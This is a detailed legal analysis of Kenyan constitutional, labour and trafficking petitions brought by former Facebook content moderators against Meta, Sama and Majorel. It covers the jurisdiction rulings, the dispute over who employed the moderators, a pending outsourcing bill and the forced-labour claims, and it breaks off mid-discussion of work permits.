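# Nzili &amp; Sumbi Advocates' constitutional, forced-labour and trafficking claims against Meta and Sama

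## What are the two cases, and can Kenyan courts hear claims against Meta?

Former Facebook content moderators are suing Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, in two cases before Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court (the labour court). The moderators reviewed posts, images and videos to decide whether they broke Facebook's rules. They worked in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company that ran Facebook's moderation centre there until 2023. They say that Meta was their true employer, that recruiters tricked many of them into what amounted to trafficking and forced labour, and that the companies violated their constitutional rights and punished them for organising and going to court. Meta and Sama deny this, and no court has yet tried the claims. The parties spent more than two years litigating the preliminary question of whether a Kenyan court could hear a claim against Meta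 at all.

### The parties and the petitions

Nzili & Sumbi Advocates, a Kenyan law firm, brought both cases, and its managing partner, Mercy Mutemi, is lead counsel. Foxglove, a London legal non-profit that has worked with Facebook moderators in several countries since 2019, supports the litigation. The first client was Daniel Motaung, a South African who joined Sama in Nairobi in 2019 and moderated Facebook posts for about six months. The firm announced his case to the media in *Whistle-blower sues Facebook and agent, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, for Human Trafficking* (2022), and sought compensation for more than 240 people. Motaung says Sama fired him for helping to launch a union, while Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

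"Sama" in the court papers is Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, the Kenyan arm of an international outsourcing group. "Meta" refers to both Meta Platforms, Inc., headquartered in Menlo Park, California, and its Dublin subsidiary, Meta Platforms Ireland Limited. The moderators sued both companies, which have defended themselves together. The second case is also against Majorel, the outsourcing company Meta hired to take over the Nairobi work from Sama in 2023.

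Each case is a constitutional petition, a suit asking a court to declare and remedy a violation of rights in the Constitution. Article 23 of the Constitution lets the judge grant any "appropriate relief", including declarations, injunctions and compensation. The form matters because the employment contracts were with Sama, so an ordinary contract claim would be against Sama rather than Meta. In a constitutional petition, the petitioner may name anyone he accuses of violating his rights. Three High Court judges held this in 2014 in a case about the Limuru Country Club, and both labour court judges who dealt with Meta's objections relied on that decision.

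| | Motaung petition | Arendse petition |
|---|---|---|
| Number | E071 of 2022 | E052 of 2023 |
| Filed | 10 May 2022 | 20 March 2023 |
| Who sued | Daniel Motaung, for himself and other current and former moderators | Kiana Monique Arendse and 42 others, later about 185 people |
| Whom | Sama and the two Meta companies | Sama, the two Meta companies and Majorel |
| Main complaints | Deceptive recruitment, forced labour, bad conditions, union-busting | Sham redundancy, refusal to rehire, low pay, damage to mental health |
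| Main orders sought | Status as Meta's direct employees, compensation, lifetime treatment, freedom to form a union | Reinstatement, damages, higher pay backdated to the start, lifelong treatment |

The number of petitioners in the second case varies between 183 and 187 across rulings and press reports. *Arendse* is the moderators' case about their dismissal, but Nothias's useful overview, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (2026), puts Motaung's name on both labour cases and gives the Arendse name to a third suit, in the High Court, about hateful content in Ethiopia. The petitioners in that third suit are Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, as Gathimba's *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (2026) correctly lists them.

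### Meta's objection and the firm's reply

Within three weeks, on 30 May 2022, Meta applied to be removed from the Motaung petition. It argued that it was a foreign company that neither resided nor traded in Kenya, that the Kenyan Constitution did not apply to it, and that Motaung had not served it properly.

Under Order 5 rule 21 of Kenya's Civil Procedure Rules, a claimant who wants to sue someone abroad must first ask the judge for leave (permission) to serve the papers outside the country, and must then deliver them. The Court of Appeal held in 2019 that a court acquires jurisdiction over a foreign defendant only through that service. Motaung did not ask for leave. His lawyers gave the papers to a law firm that had answered his demand letter on Meta's behalf and had agreed to accept them. Meta then appeared through different lawyers and "under protest", meaning it came to court only to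 object.

Meta's lawyers argued that Kenyan law, including the Constitution, does not apply outside Kenya, so corporations in California and Dublin could not breach the Constitution. They said that ruling otherwise would intrude on the sovereignty of the United States and Ireland. They added that Sama, a Kenyan company, accepted full responsibility as Motaung's employer.

Mutemi's side answered that the case did not require the court to act outside Kenya, because Motaung had worked at Sama's premises on Mombasa Road in Nairobi and the alleged violations happened there. The High Court had held in a 2021 case against Lufthansa that a Kenyan court acts outside its territory only when the violations took place elsewhere. As for whether the Constitution covers companies, Article 20 makes the Bill of Rights binding on "all persons" and Article 260 counts a company as a person.

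The firm also argued that Meta trades in Kenya. Facebook has millions of users there, Meta sells advertising aimed at them, and it pays Kenya's digital service tax. Mutemi cited two foreign decisions to argue that a company can do business in a country without an office there. In one, an Australian court found that Valve, an American company, carried on business in Australia because it had many online customers there and earned substantial revenue from them. In the other, a Canadian appeal court thought it artificial to separate a company's physical presence from its virtual one.

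The reply about territory looks stronger than the one about trade because it does not depend on where Meta keeps its offices or books its revenue. It does depend on Meta having been involved in what happened on Mombasa Road, which is also disputed. That dispute is largely the same as the one over who employed the moderators, and this overlap explains much of what the judges did next.

### February 2023: Motaung loses most of the argument and keeps the case

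Justice Jacob Gakeri of Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court gave the first ruling on 6 February 2023, in *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023). He sided with Meta on most of the points about trade and service. Motaung had argued that Meta should have to prove that it did not do business in Kenya, because it held the relevant documents. Gakeri held that the person who alleges something must prove it, and he expected strong evidence. Under the Companies Act, a foreign company that wants to trade in Kenya must register, keep a registered office and file financial statements, and the Registrar's list of such companies is open to inspection. Motaung had produced no registered address for Meta, and many of his documents were internet printouts that Gakeri thought poorly authenticated.

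The judge was not satisfied that the court had "assumed jurisdiction" over Meta. He also observed that Motaung's contract was with Sama and that, on a first look, Meta was not a party to it.

Yet Gakeri refused to strike Meta out. Motaung said he had evidence that Meta had assigned and supervised his work, and Gakeri thought it premature to remove the company before anyone had examined its dealings with Sama. In his view, faulty service could be corrected, and dismissing the claim over it would leave "certain questions unanswered". He rejected Meta's application and gave Motaung the chance to serve the company properly.

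Gakeri's test for trading is open to criticism. He was looking for *lawful* trading by a registered company, so a business that sells to Kenyans without registering does not count as trading in Kenya. Nothias complains that the lack of registration lets technology companies be "both fully present and strategically absent". The practical damage to Motaung was limited, though, because he could still ask for leave to serve Meta abroad, which he did the same day.

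That took almost a year. Meta appealed and asked Kenya's Court of Appeal to freeze the case in the meantime. The court refused on 28 July 2023 in *Meta Platforms, Inc & another v Motaung & another* (2023). The judges distinguished a court's power over a type of dispute from its power over particular parties and from time limits. Nobody doubted that this was a labour dispute or said that it came too late, and Meta claimed no immunity. Meta objected that it was foreign, but the judges said that issue needed evidence at a trial. According to Nothias, Gakeri granted leave on 23 January 2024 to serve Meta in the United States and Ireland. Mutemi later told the appeal judges that the papers had been sent by international courier and e-mail.

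### April 2023: physical or virtual space

Having learned from the first petition, the firm asked for leave to serve Meta abroad at the outset of the second. Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi (Nduma in the court's reports, often Nderi in the press) granted it on 20 March 2023, the day of filing.

The judge also made several interim orders, which are temporary orders that protect the parties' positions until a later hearing without deciding who is right. They barred the companies from carrying out the redundancies, Meta from replacing the moderators, and Meta and Majorel from rejecting applicants for having worked through Sama. He made the orders *ex parte*, after hearing only the moderators' side.

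Meta asked the judge to cancel the orders and dismiss the petition against it. Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court dismissed Meta's objections on 20 April 2023 in *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). Meta had raised them as a preliminary objection, a way to end a case early on a pure point of law. A party who uses it must accept, for the sake of argument, every fact the other side has pleaded. Meta had instead disputed the facts, denying that it traded in Kenya or employed anyone there, and had filed no affidavit (sworn statement) in support.

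Nduma went further than Gakeri on two points. The moderators said they worked inside software that Meta owned and controlled, and he held that the alleged violations could have taken place in a physical or virtual space, as long as it fell within the court's jurisdiction in Kenya. He also held that a person "in control and authority over another" can violate the other's rights without a contract between them. This is the closest any of the rulings comes to holding that the Constitution binds Meta, but it only concerns what the moderators may try to prove. Nduma left it to the trial to decide whether Meta controlled them and whether it violated their rights.

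The remark about virtual space is also easy to read too broadly. He was referring to virtual space in Kenya, and the moderators were in Nairobi. He did not say that Kenyan courts may police whatever happens on Facebook.

Foxglove's *Facebook loses the argument (again) as judge rules they must face Kenyan* (2023) presented the outcome as a second judicial rejection of the claim that Meta does not operate in Kenya. This reading favours Foxglove's own side, since Gakeri had held that Motaung had not proved that Meta traded there, and Nduma held that the question was unsuitable for a preliminary objection. Foxglove also quoted Nduma's words that Meta had "rightly been placed" within the court's territorial jurisdiction, but Nduma added in the same sentence that the purpose was to let Meta defend the case. He attributed the difference between his ruling and Gakeri's to service, because one set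 of petitioners had obtained leave and the other had not.

### September 2024: the Court of Appeal sends the facts to trial

Meta appealed against both rulings. Three judges of Kenya's Court of Appeal heard the appeals together in May 2024 and dismissed them on 20 September 2024 in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024).

The judges understood Meta to be objecting that it was foreign and did no business in Kenya, rather than disputing the labour court's jurisdiction, meaning its power to hear this type of case. Before agreeing with Meta, they said, a court would have to know whether Meta does virtual business, whether such business is "borderless" and so available in Kenya, whether the violations occurred in Kenya, and whether Meta employed Motaung. These were questions of fact that went too deep into the dispute to be settled early, even with an affidavit from Meta.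 In the Arendse case, the judges put the employment question in the same category, along with whether the moderators had hidden their contracts with Sama from the court.

The judges also relied on the rule that Kenyan courts strike out a suit without a trial only when it is so hopeless that no amendment could save it. They found no error in how Gakeri and Nduma had used their discretion.

Meta also argued that the interim orders broke the labour court's rules, which cap an *ex parte* injunction at fourteen days, with one extension of up to fourteen more. Nduma had extended his injunction until the hearing of the moderators' application, with no end date. Mutemi replied that constitutional petitions have separate rules, which contain no such cap. The judges agreed with her, relying on the wide remedies in Article 23. They were satisfied that Nduma had seen, on a first look, a threat to the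 moderators' constitutional rights, and that this justified protecting them while they waited.

Musambi (2024), in *Kenya*, reported for the Associated Press that Meta had lost its appeal against a ruling that it could be sued over the sackings. JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023) had already said of Gakeri's ruling that Meta "can be sued". This describes the practical result fairly, since Meta must stay in the case and answer it. But no court has decided whether Meta does business in Kenya or is subject to its Constitution, although the phrase suggests that one has. Nothias makes a version of this mistake, writing that Meta's extensive operations in Kenya helped to convince Gakeri. The words Nothias quotes in support come from the judge's summary of Motaung's own case.

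Meta can therefore still argue at trial that it does not trade in Kenya and is not anyone's employer there, even though another labour court judge provisionally called it the moderators' principal employer in June 2023. It can no longer win on these points before any witness gives evidence.

### Where the petitions stand in December 2026

Neither petition has yet been decided on its merits. The parties to the Arendse petition tried to settle in August 2023, with Kenya's former Chief Justice Willy Mutunga as mediator and 21 days to reach a deal. The talks failed, and Mutemi accused the companies of "buying time". Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023) reports that in December 2023 Nduma declined to punish Meta over unpaid wages under the interim orders, finding no deliberate breach.

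The 2024 appeal judgment did not lead quickly to a trial. Nduma was due to rule in both petitions on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed the rulings without setting a new date. Capital News' *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) quoted one petitioner, Naftali Wambalo, calling the delay a "profound failure". The group was considering an appeal to the Chief Justice to speed up the process.

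The labour court ruled in the moderators' favour in April. It is now handling the two petitions together, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to appear for cross-examination on her affidavit. The moderators say she misled the court by stating that Meta played no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. People who had sworn affidavits for Sama and for the occupational safety authorities must also appear. The court refused Sama's request to dismiss an amended version of Motaung's petition and told both companies to answer it. Mutemi said the ruling "finally opens the door" to a hearing, for which the court had yet to set a date.

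That appears to be the latest substantial step, though smaller procedural ones may have gone unreported. In November 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged* (Ngugi, 2026) described the legal fight as an ongoing test of Meta's responsibility. The article was prompted by a statement from The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, which called for compensation and for investigations of the companies.

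The amended Motaung petition seems to be the closest the firm has come to a new claim against Meta and Sama since 2024. In August 2026, Muthoni (2026) reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 former workers were suing both companies in a new suit, partly over footage from Meta's smart glasses. A different lawyer, Lawrence Kiptanui, represents them, and their case is separate from these two.

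## Was Meta the moderators' true employer?

The moderators signed their employment contracts with Sama. Kenyan law requires the employer to pay wages, give notice of redundancy and answer for unfair dismissal, so much of Meta's liability depends on whether a court finds that it employed the moderators despite those contracts. Meta could be liable for some claims even if it did not, because in Justice Nduma's view a company can violate the constitutional rights of people it controls but has no contract with. But a court could hardly order Meta to reinstate moderators it had never employed.

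The answer also matters outside Kenya. Meta's partner companies employ over 15,000 reviewers, according to a Meta web page that the moderators put in evidence. In *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (June 2023), Foxglove argued that if Meta, TikTok or OpenAI is the true employer of such workers, it cannot leave their treatment to the outsourcing company.

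### The legal tests

Under section 2 of Kenya's Employment Act, an employer is a person or company that "has entered into a contract of service to employ any individual". The definition also includes the employer's "agent, foreman, manager or factor", a factor being someone who does business on another's behalf. A contract of service, or employment contract, can be oral or implied, so Meta could have been the moderators' employer even without signing a contract.

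The words about agents make an agent an employer alongside the company it acts for, but they do not make a client an employer merely because another firm hired people to do the client's work. The moderators still need an employment contract with Meta, whether a court implies one from the way they worked or finds that Sama made one on Meta's behalf.

To decide when such a contract exists, the labour court turned to *Cable & Wireless v Muscat*, a 2006 English Court of Appeal decision. The judges in that case identified the essentials as an obligation to provide work for pay, an obligation to do the work, and control. The pay could come directly or through someone else.

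Kenyan case law puts less weight on control. In *Everret Aviation v Kenya Revenue Authority* (2013), a High Court judge held that control over the work and its integration into the employer's business were "no longer conclusive", and that the documents and the way the worker was paid were critical. That approach makes Sama's letters and payslips more important, though it also raises the question of where the money came from.

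### One video, from Facebook to the payslip

Suppose a Facebook user posts a video in Amharic. According to affidavits summarised in Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), Meta's moderation software, SRT, assigns it to a moderator in Nairobi as a "ticket". Mahlet Yilma Lemma, whom Sama recruited from Ethiopia in 2019, said she was told to watch the first and last 15 seconds of a video, decide whether it broke Facebook's rules, and leave it up or take it down. Meta writes those rules, the Community Standards.

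SRT records how long moderators take and how accurate their decisions are. The moderators say it also logs time away from the screen, including bathroom breaks. Sama's managers copy the moderators' results from SRT, and these help determine the performance-based pay on their payslips. The moderators also say that Meta supplies the money for their pay and factors in any bonus before sending it to Sama.

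Sama denied Lemma's claim that moderators were under pressure to finish each ticket within 60 seconds, and denied disciplining or dismissing anyone over speed. It also objected that her figure of up to 1,000 tickets a day implied a 16-hour day. That is roughly right if every ticket takes a full minute, but Lemma had given a minute as the upper limit and 500 to 1,000 tickets as the daily range. At a minute each, 500 tickets would take a little over eight hours.

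Sama handled most aspects of the moderators' employment other than the tickets themselves. It interviewed and hired the moderators, trained them for about a month in Facebook's policies, and gave them desks on Mombasa Road. It arranged their shifts and leave, provided counsellors and medical insurance, and issued the payslips. A moderator who wanted to move off the night shift asked a Sama team leader. Meta therefore controlled what counted as good work, while Sama controlled who did it, where and when.

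### Justice Ongaya's finding

On 2 June 2023, Justice Byram Ongaya, who was handling the Arendse case while Nduma was on leave, granted the moderators' request for interim orders to last until trial. In the same ruling, he held that the two Meta companies were "the primary or principal employers" and that Sama was their agent.

Ongaya began with the evidence of Annpeace Alwala, a Sama vice-president, who had sworn, in agreement with the moderators, that the work consisted of moderating content on Meta's sites and that people could do it only through SRT. He concluded that Meta "owned the job" and so was obliged to provide it. He found that Meta exercised control through the operating requirements and performance standards it imposed. In his view, Meta also provided the pay, which Sama passed on. He compared Sama's role to that of a human resource manager who recruits and trains staff and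 supplies a physical workplace.

Ongaya then read the contract papers of one moderator, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan. Her 2021 offer letter set her gross pay at 60,000 Kenyan shillings a month but did not identify the employer. A year later, a Sama director signed an extension that described her as a content moderator with "Samasource Delivery Center". Ongaya took this to mean that Sama was acting as agent for the owner of the work. This is the least convincing step in the ruling. The offer had promised that Sama would pay for work permits, and a reader who did not already think Meta was the employer would probably conclude that Sama issued both letters on its own behalf.

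Much more rests on the outsourcing contract. The companies said Meta had outsourced the work, but none of them produced the contract. Ongaya accepted that Meta was entitled to hire a company to supply or manage moderators. But as owner of the work and the digital workspace, Meta had to show how the contract divided an employer's obligations and how the arrangement protected the moderators' right to fair labour practices under Article 41. He held that without that evidence, the obligations stayed with Meta.

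Ongaya contrasted the case with *Opige v Bollore Africa Logistics*, a 2022 labour court decision. In that case, the parties had produced the outsourcing agreement, the contractor admitted that it employed the workers, and the court held that the contractor was their sole employer. So Ongaya was not treating every company that outsources as an employer, and a contract that clearly gave Sama the employer's duties might have changed his mind.

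In effect, Ongaya made Meta prove that it was *not* the employer. Four months earlier, Justice Gakeri had done the opposite, holding that Motaung had to prove that Meta traded in Kenya. Ongaya's approach has some merit, since the moderators could hardly produce a contract that only the companies held. But he also had less of the companies' evidence than he might have, because he had struck out Meta's only affidavit, which was dated a month in the future and bore an Irish notary's signature that nobody had authenticated. He also struck out Majorel's affidavits because the lawyer who witnessed them had no current practising certificate. By his account, Meta's affidavit was mostly legal argument that its lawyers had made anyway, so the loss may have been small.

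Ongaya held that both Facebook and Sama were the moderators' employers, Sama because the statutory definition of an employer includes agents. Foxglove's announcement left out the finding about Sama. It said Ongaya had found Facebook, and not Sama, to be the "true employer", but added that this finding would need confirming when the main case was heard.

### The outsourcing defence

Meta argued that it hires service providers, which then hire moderators. It said it had no part in recruiting the moderators or in Sama's redundancies, and could not extend contracts to which it was not a party. *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (Muthoni, 2024) quotes its senior counsel, Fred Ojiambo, as telling the court that "we do not have any contract with the petitioners". Mutemi answered that Meta was paying Sama for the moderators' work.

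The moderators also pointed out that Meta called Sama a "partner" in its documents and used the phrase "our moderator". This is weak evidence, because companies use "partner" loosely and the web page in question refers to reviewers "employed by our partners", which is consistent with Meta's defence that Sama employed the moderators.

Sama accepted that it was the employer. Alwala swore that Sama's managers, not Meta's, tracked the moderators' work. She said that the moderators followed Meta's policies but were under Sama's control at all times, and that Sama enforced the quality standards. She also denied that Sama and Meta had any direct legal relationship, saying that Meta had outsourced the work to Sama's parent company, which had subcontracted it to Sama.

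Alwala's affidavit appears inconsistent on this last point. Elsewhere she stated that Sama had entered into two service contracts with Meta, one for moderation and one for annotation (labelling data). She may have been using "Sama" loosely to mean the whole group, but the companies could have settled basic facts such as the number of contracts and the parties to them by producing the documents. Alwala also said that Sama had moved the moderators' last working day because Meta wanted time for its new provider to get ready. This fits badly with Meta's claim that it had no influence over the redundancies, though it does not make Meta the employer.

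Majorel's lawyer raised the most serious legal objection, arguing on appeal that Ongaya had misapplied *Muscat* because a court has no need to imply an employment contract when another company accepts that it is the employer. If courts imply contracts to explain working relationships that the written contracts don't, there seems to be no need for one here, because the moderators had contracts with Sama. The moderators could reply that they don't need an implied contract, because Sama signed the existing ones as Meta's agent. They would then have to show that Sama had authority to hire people on Meta's behalf, and the best evidence of that is probably the outsourcing contract, which nobody has produced.

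### The Court of Appeal sets the finding aside

Sama, Meta and Majorel all appealed, and three judges of the Court of Appeal allowed their appeals on 20 September 2024. The same day, the court refused to remove Meta from the two petitions. Kenya Law published the judgment as *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), KECA 1152 of 2024. Its first paragraph misdates Ongaya's ruling to June 2024, and a later one mistakenly attributes to Sama the claim that Meta's managers tracked the moderators' work, when Alwala swore the opposite.

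The judges objected to Ongaya deciding the point about Meta at all, and did not consider whether he was right. The moderators had applied for an interim injunction, and the Kenyan test for one comes from *Giella v Cassman Brown* (1973). The applicant must first show a prima facie case, meaning one with a probability of success on a first look, and must also show that he would otherwise suffer harm that damages could not repair. If the court is still in doubt, it decides on the balance of convenience, that is, which side would suffer more from the wrong order. An interim order that compels someone to act requires a stronger case and special circumstances.

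Under this test, Ongaya could have said that the evidence about SRT gave the moderators a case against Meta with a probability of success, then considered harm and convenience. Instead, he interpreted the contracts and declared who the employers were before any witness had been cross-examined and, according to Majorel's lawyer, before the companies had filed their answers to the petition. The appeal judges thought he "was actually writing a final judgment" and called this a grave error. They found the same fault in his orders. For instance, extending the moderators' contracts until the end of the case could redefine the parties' obligations while they were still disputing who employed whom.

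One of Mutemi's two grounds for defending the finding was that Ongaya had to identify the employer before he could ask whether it had given the required redundancy notices. She was right that he needed some view on this, but a provisional one would have been enough. The appeal judges left the question to be decided on the evidence at trial.

She also argued, on procedural grounds, that Meta could not appeal against the finding about it. A party can appeal only against a judgment, decree or order, not a judge's observations, and the finding was in Ongaya's reasoning rather than his formal orders. By her count, 13 of Meta's 24 grounds of appeal attacked mere observations. The judges agreed that the finding was not in the orders but said this did not matter, because the finding could still prejudice a fair trial.

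Ten paragraphs later the judges accepted the same argument on another issue. Sama and Majorel had challenged Ongaya's decision to strike out affidavits, and the judges held that nobody could appeal against it because he had made it in the body of the ruling and not in an order. They did not explain why they treated the two issues differently. One possible and sensible reason is that the employer finding supported orders that were themselves open to appeal, so the judges had to examine the finding to review those orders.

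The judges set aside the ruling "in its entirety", with everything that followed from it, and dismissed the moderators' application of 17 March 2023. Each side paid its own costs. Muthoni reported the judges as saying it was unfair to make the earlier orders before hearing the companies' side. The companies had in fact argued against the application before Ongaya, but they had not yet had a full hearing of the evidence.

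The finding that Meta was the principal employer therefore has no legal force, even provisionally. The appeal judges expressly declined to make findings on matters still awaiting trial, so their judgment does not establish that Meta was *not* the employer either. Mutemi can put the same evidence and the same reading of *Muscat* to the trial judge, and the companies can produce the outsourcing contract or explain its absence. The labour court has also ordered the cross-examination of Meta's Laura O'Hanlon, which bears directly on the issue.

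### A bill that would change the definition

Parliament may change the statute before the trial judge applies it. Senator Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate's majority leader, sponsored the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which is dated 11 November 2024, less than two months after the appeal judgments. Mzalendo, a site that tracks Kenya's Parliament, reproduces the text in *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024).

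Clause 10 would rewrite the Employment Act's definitions. "Employee" would expressly cover people who work, remotely or on site, for outsourcing and IT-service companies. The definition of "employer" would drop "factor" but keep "agent, foreman or manager", a small change because those three words cover so much. Clause 11 matters more to the moderators. It would make an outsourcing company responsible for every claim its workers bring over their employment contracts, and the company could not argue in its defence that someone else benefited from the work. It would also have to ensure that its workers had the necessary tools, even if the client owned the tools.

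Opponents describe this as immunity for technology companies. Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* used that word, and Radio Generation's *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms' immunity law* reported the workers' view that the bill places liability "solely" on the outsourcing firm. The clauses contain neither word and do not forbid a worker to sue the client. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presented them as a way to hold outsourcing firms accountable, and quoted a lawyer's concern that the provisions might scare those firms off.

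The workers' fear is still reasonable. Clause 11 treats the outsourcing company as the employer and the client only as a beneficiary. Ongaya had inferred from Meta's ownership of the software that it was the employer, but under the new clause a client's ownership of the tools would look like a normal feature of outsourcing. Meta could argue that Parliament had chosen who should answer for employees' claims. That argument would be weaker against claims that do not arise from the employment contract, such as trafficking. Clauses 10 to 12 also do not address pending cases, so their effect on the two petitions would be open to dispute.

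Cheruiyot defended the outsourcing clause, saying the trade ministry had proposed it for an industry that employs thousands and could employ millions. *Outrage over proposed law to gag tech workers* (Kihaki, 2024) also reports him as saying that Kenyan labour law would still apply to disputes. The Nation report gives the aim as competing for outsourcing work with countries such as India and the Philippines.

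Kevin Rotich (2026) reported a different argument from Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, in *Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers*. Ichung'wah said the existing Act fails to recognise remote workers because it assumes an appointment letter and a physical workplace. Express recognition would give those workers more certainty, but the Act already covers oral and implied contracts. His argument also supports clause 10 much better than clause 11.

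In September 2025, 35 tech workers, supported by The Oversight Lab, asked the High Court to stop the bill. According to *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* (Nderi, 2025), they said that Meta and Sama had lobbied for the bill after losing in court, that President William Ruto had promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, and that the Senate had denied the workers a hearing. *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown* (Mutura, 2025) reports that the workers called this "legislative capture".

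Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed the petition in 2026 without deciding whether any of that was true. *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill* (Lawi, 2026) reported that June that he held a bill is not yet law and the National Assembly could still amend or reject it. The workers could put their views to the Assembly and return to court if the Assembly violated their right to participate.

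Ruto signed a different bill of the same name, which dealt with financial institutions, in December 2024. Kipruto (2026), in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*, seems to confuse the two when he describes the pending bill as mainly about banking and microfinance. He also reported that union leaders wanted changes to clauses 10, 11 and 12 of the pending bill. One leader, Frida Mwangi of the Kenya Union of Gig Workers, called it "a good bill" that neglected workers at outsourcing firms.

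The Senate passed the bill in August 2025. By July 2026 it had reached its second reading in the National Assembly, which was due to resume the debate on 28 July. Mzalendo's tracker still showed no presidential assent in late November.

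## Was the recruitment trafficking, and was the work forced labour?

The most serious accusation in the litigation is that Sama tricked people into moving to Nairobi for work they had not agreed to do and could not freely leave. Mutemi called it "modern slavery" when she filed the first petition. This claim depends less than the others on who employed the moderators, because Kenyan law forbids anyone to traffic people or use forced labour. The evidence that Sama misled recruits looks fairly strong, at least for some of those it hired in 2019. It is harder to show that the moderators worked under threat of a penalty, and whether they did probably varies by moderator.

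### The legal elements

Article 30 of the Constitution prohibits slavery, servitude and forced labour without defining them. Under Article 25, the state may not limit the freedom from slavery and servitude for any reason, but this protection does not cover forced labour.

The standard definition of forced labour comes from the International Labour Organization's Forced Labour Convention of 1930, which Kenya has ratified. It covers work that someone exacts from a person "under the menace of any penalty" and that the person has not offered to do voluntarily. Both conditions must be met, so a worker who hates the job but can leave without a penalty is not doing forced labour. Section 4 of Kenya's Employment Act bans using forced labour or recruiting people for it. The Act defines the term much as the convention does, but adds that a penalty can be the loss of rights or privileges, which could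 help people whose right to live in Kenya depended on their job.

Trafficking has three elements under the Counter-Trafficking in Persons Act of 2010. The trafficker must commit an act such as recruiting, transporting or harbouring someone, and must use means such as force, fraud, deception or the abuse of that person's vulnerability. The purpose must be exploitation, which includes slavery, servitude and forced labour. Once the victim has proved the means, her consent is no defence. The victim need not cross a border, so a Kenyan hired in Nairobi could qualify.

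A false job advertisement can therefore be part of trafficking, but it isn't enough on its own. If the job is unpleasant but voluntary, the recruiter has misled the applicant without trafficking her. In practice, to prove trafficking, the moderators probably have to prove both that they were subjected to forced labour or servitude and that Sama recruited them for that purpose.

### What Sama told recruits

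Nzili & Sumbi Advocates based the claim on Sama's job advertisements. One was for "Zulu Speaking Call Centre Agents (Based in Kenya)" and another for an "Agent at Samasource". The Motaung petition alleges that Sama chose such descriptions to trick people into becoming Facebook moderators. It also alleges that Sama targeted young people from disadvantaged backgrounds in Kenya, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Africa and Namibia.

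According to the firm, Sama explained the job only after recruits had signed a contract and a strict non-disclosure agreement, and it did not let them keep copies of either. The firm also says that migrant workers did not receive the full relocation allowance Sama had promised before they left home.

Motaung says Sama first told him it would shortlist him for a post as "Quality Analyst". On 26 February 2019 it offered him the job of "Content Moderator", and he started about two weeks later. So he knew the job title before he began, but he complains that nobody had told him what the title meant.

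The advertisements are evidence of deception. The non-disclosure agreements are less useful to the forced labour claim, because they penalise talking about the work rather than leaving it. They may still have isolated people. Gebrekidan, the moderator whose offer letter Ongaya analysed, said hers stopped her from discussing her work even with her family. The missing allowance would have left migrants with less money to travel home, though on its own it looks more like an unpaid debt than a threat.

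### Mahlet Yilma Lemma's account

Lemma's affidavit gives the most detailed account of how Sama recruited someone from abroad. Justice Ongaya summarised it in his June 2023 ruling, which Kenya Law published. Lemma was living in Ethiopia in April 2019 when she learned that Sama wanted Amharic-speaking call centre agents in Nairobi. Sama offered a salary of over 500 US dollars, an air ticket, a work permit and a month's accommodation. Successful applicants had to be ready to move within ten days.

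The interviewer asked Lemma what she thought of the LGBTQIA+ community and what she found offensive on social media. She thought these were odd questions for a call centre job, but she needed the work. Her offer letter, dated 23 April, said "Content Moderator". Lemma says she did not know what that was and that nobody had mentioned it at the interview. She flew to Nairobi four days later and found out in training, which began with Facebook's policy on graphic content. She says the trainers did not discuss how the material might affect her. She was still moderating when Sama announced the redundancies in January 2023.

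Alwala, the Sama vice-president, answered that the letter clearly named the job. She said Sama showed recruits samples of the content during training and had wellness professionals assess their resilience before they moderated anything. She also said that recruits could turn the job down, that those who failed the assessment could drop out, and that nobody complained at the time that the training was rushed. The moderators replied that they had known what the job was called but not what it involved, and that they could not take notes in training.

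Sama can dispute little about the first element of trafficking, the act, because Alwala admitted that the company had recruited Lemma as an Amharic speaker. The act is much harder to prove against Meta, because the moderators would have to show that Sama recruited on Meta's behalf.

The evidence of deception is also quite good. According to Ongaya's summary of Alwala's reply, she did not deny that Sama had advertised for call centre agents. Her defence was that the letter made the job clear, but most people in 2019 would not have understood from the title "Content Moderator" that they would be watching killings. The interview questions could help either side, because they gave Lemma a hint about the work but also suggest that Sama was already selecting moderators while advertising for something else.

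Sama's point about the samples does not answer the claim that it deceived Lemma into moving, because she had already left Ethiopia by the time she could have seen any. The samples do matter to whether she then agreed to do the work.

Deception will be harder to prove for some later recruits. In April 2021, Sama e-mailed Gebrekidan that she had been successful in her interview "for the position of Content Moderator", so it was apparently using the job's real title in interviews by then. But she and the other applicants say they learned only in training that the work was for Facebook.

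### Can dependence on a work permit be a penalty?

If Sama deceived Lemma, she had not volunteered to moderate content when she boarded the plane. But after training she knew what the work was, and she did it for more than three years. To call this forced labour, a court would have to find that some threat kept her in the job.

Ongaya's summary of her affidavit includes no claim that Sama took her passport, held her to a debt or threatened her if she left. The pressure she describes came mainly from her immigration status. Foreign moderators' permits depended on their employment, so losing the job meant losing the right to stay. Lemma's identity card for foreigners expired in September 2022, and she says Sama repeatedly promised to renew it but didn't. She also says political instability prevented her from returning to Ethiopia.

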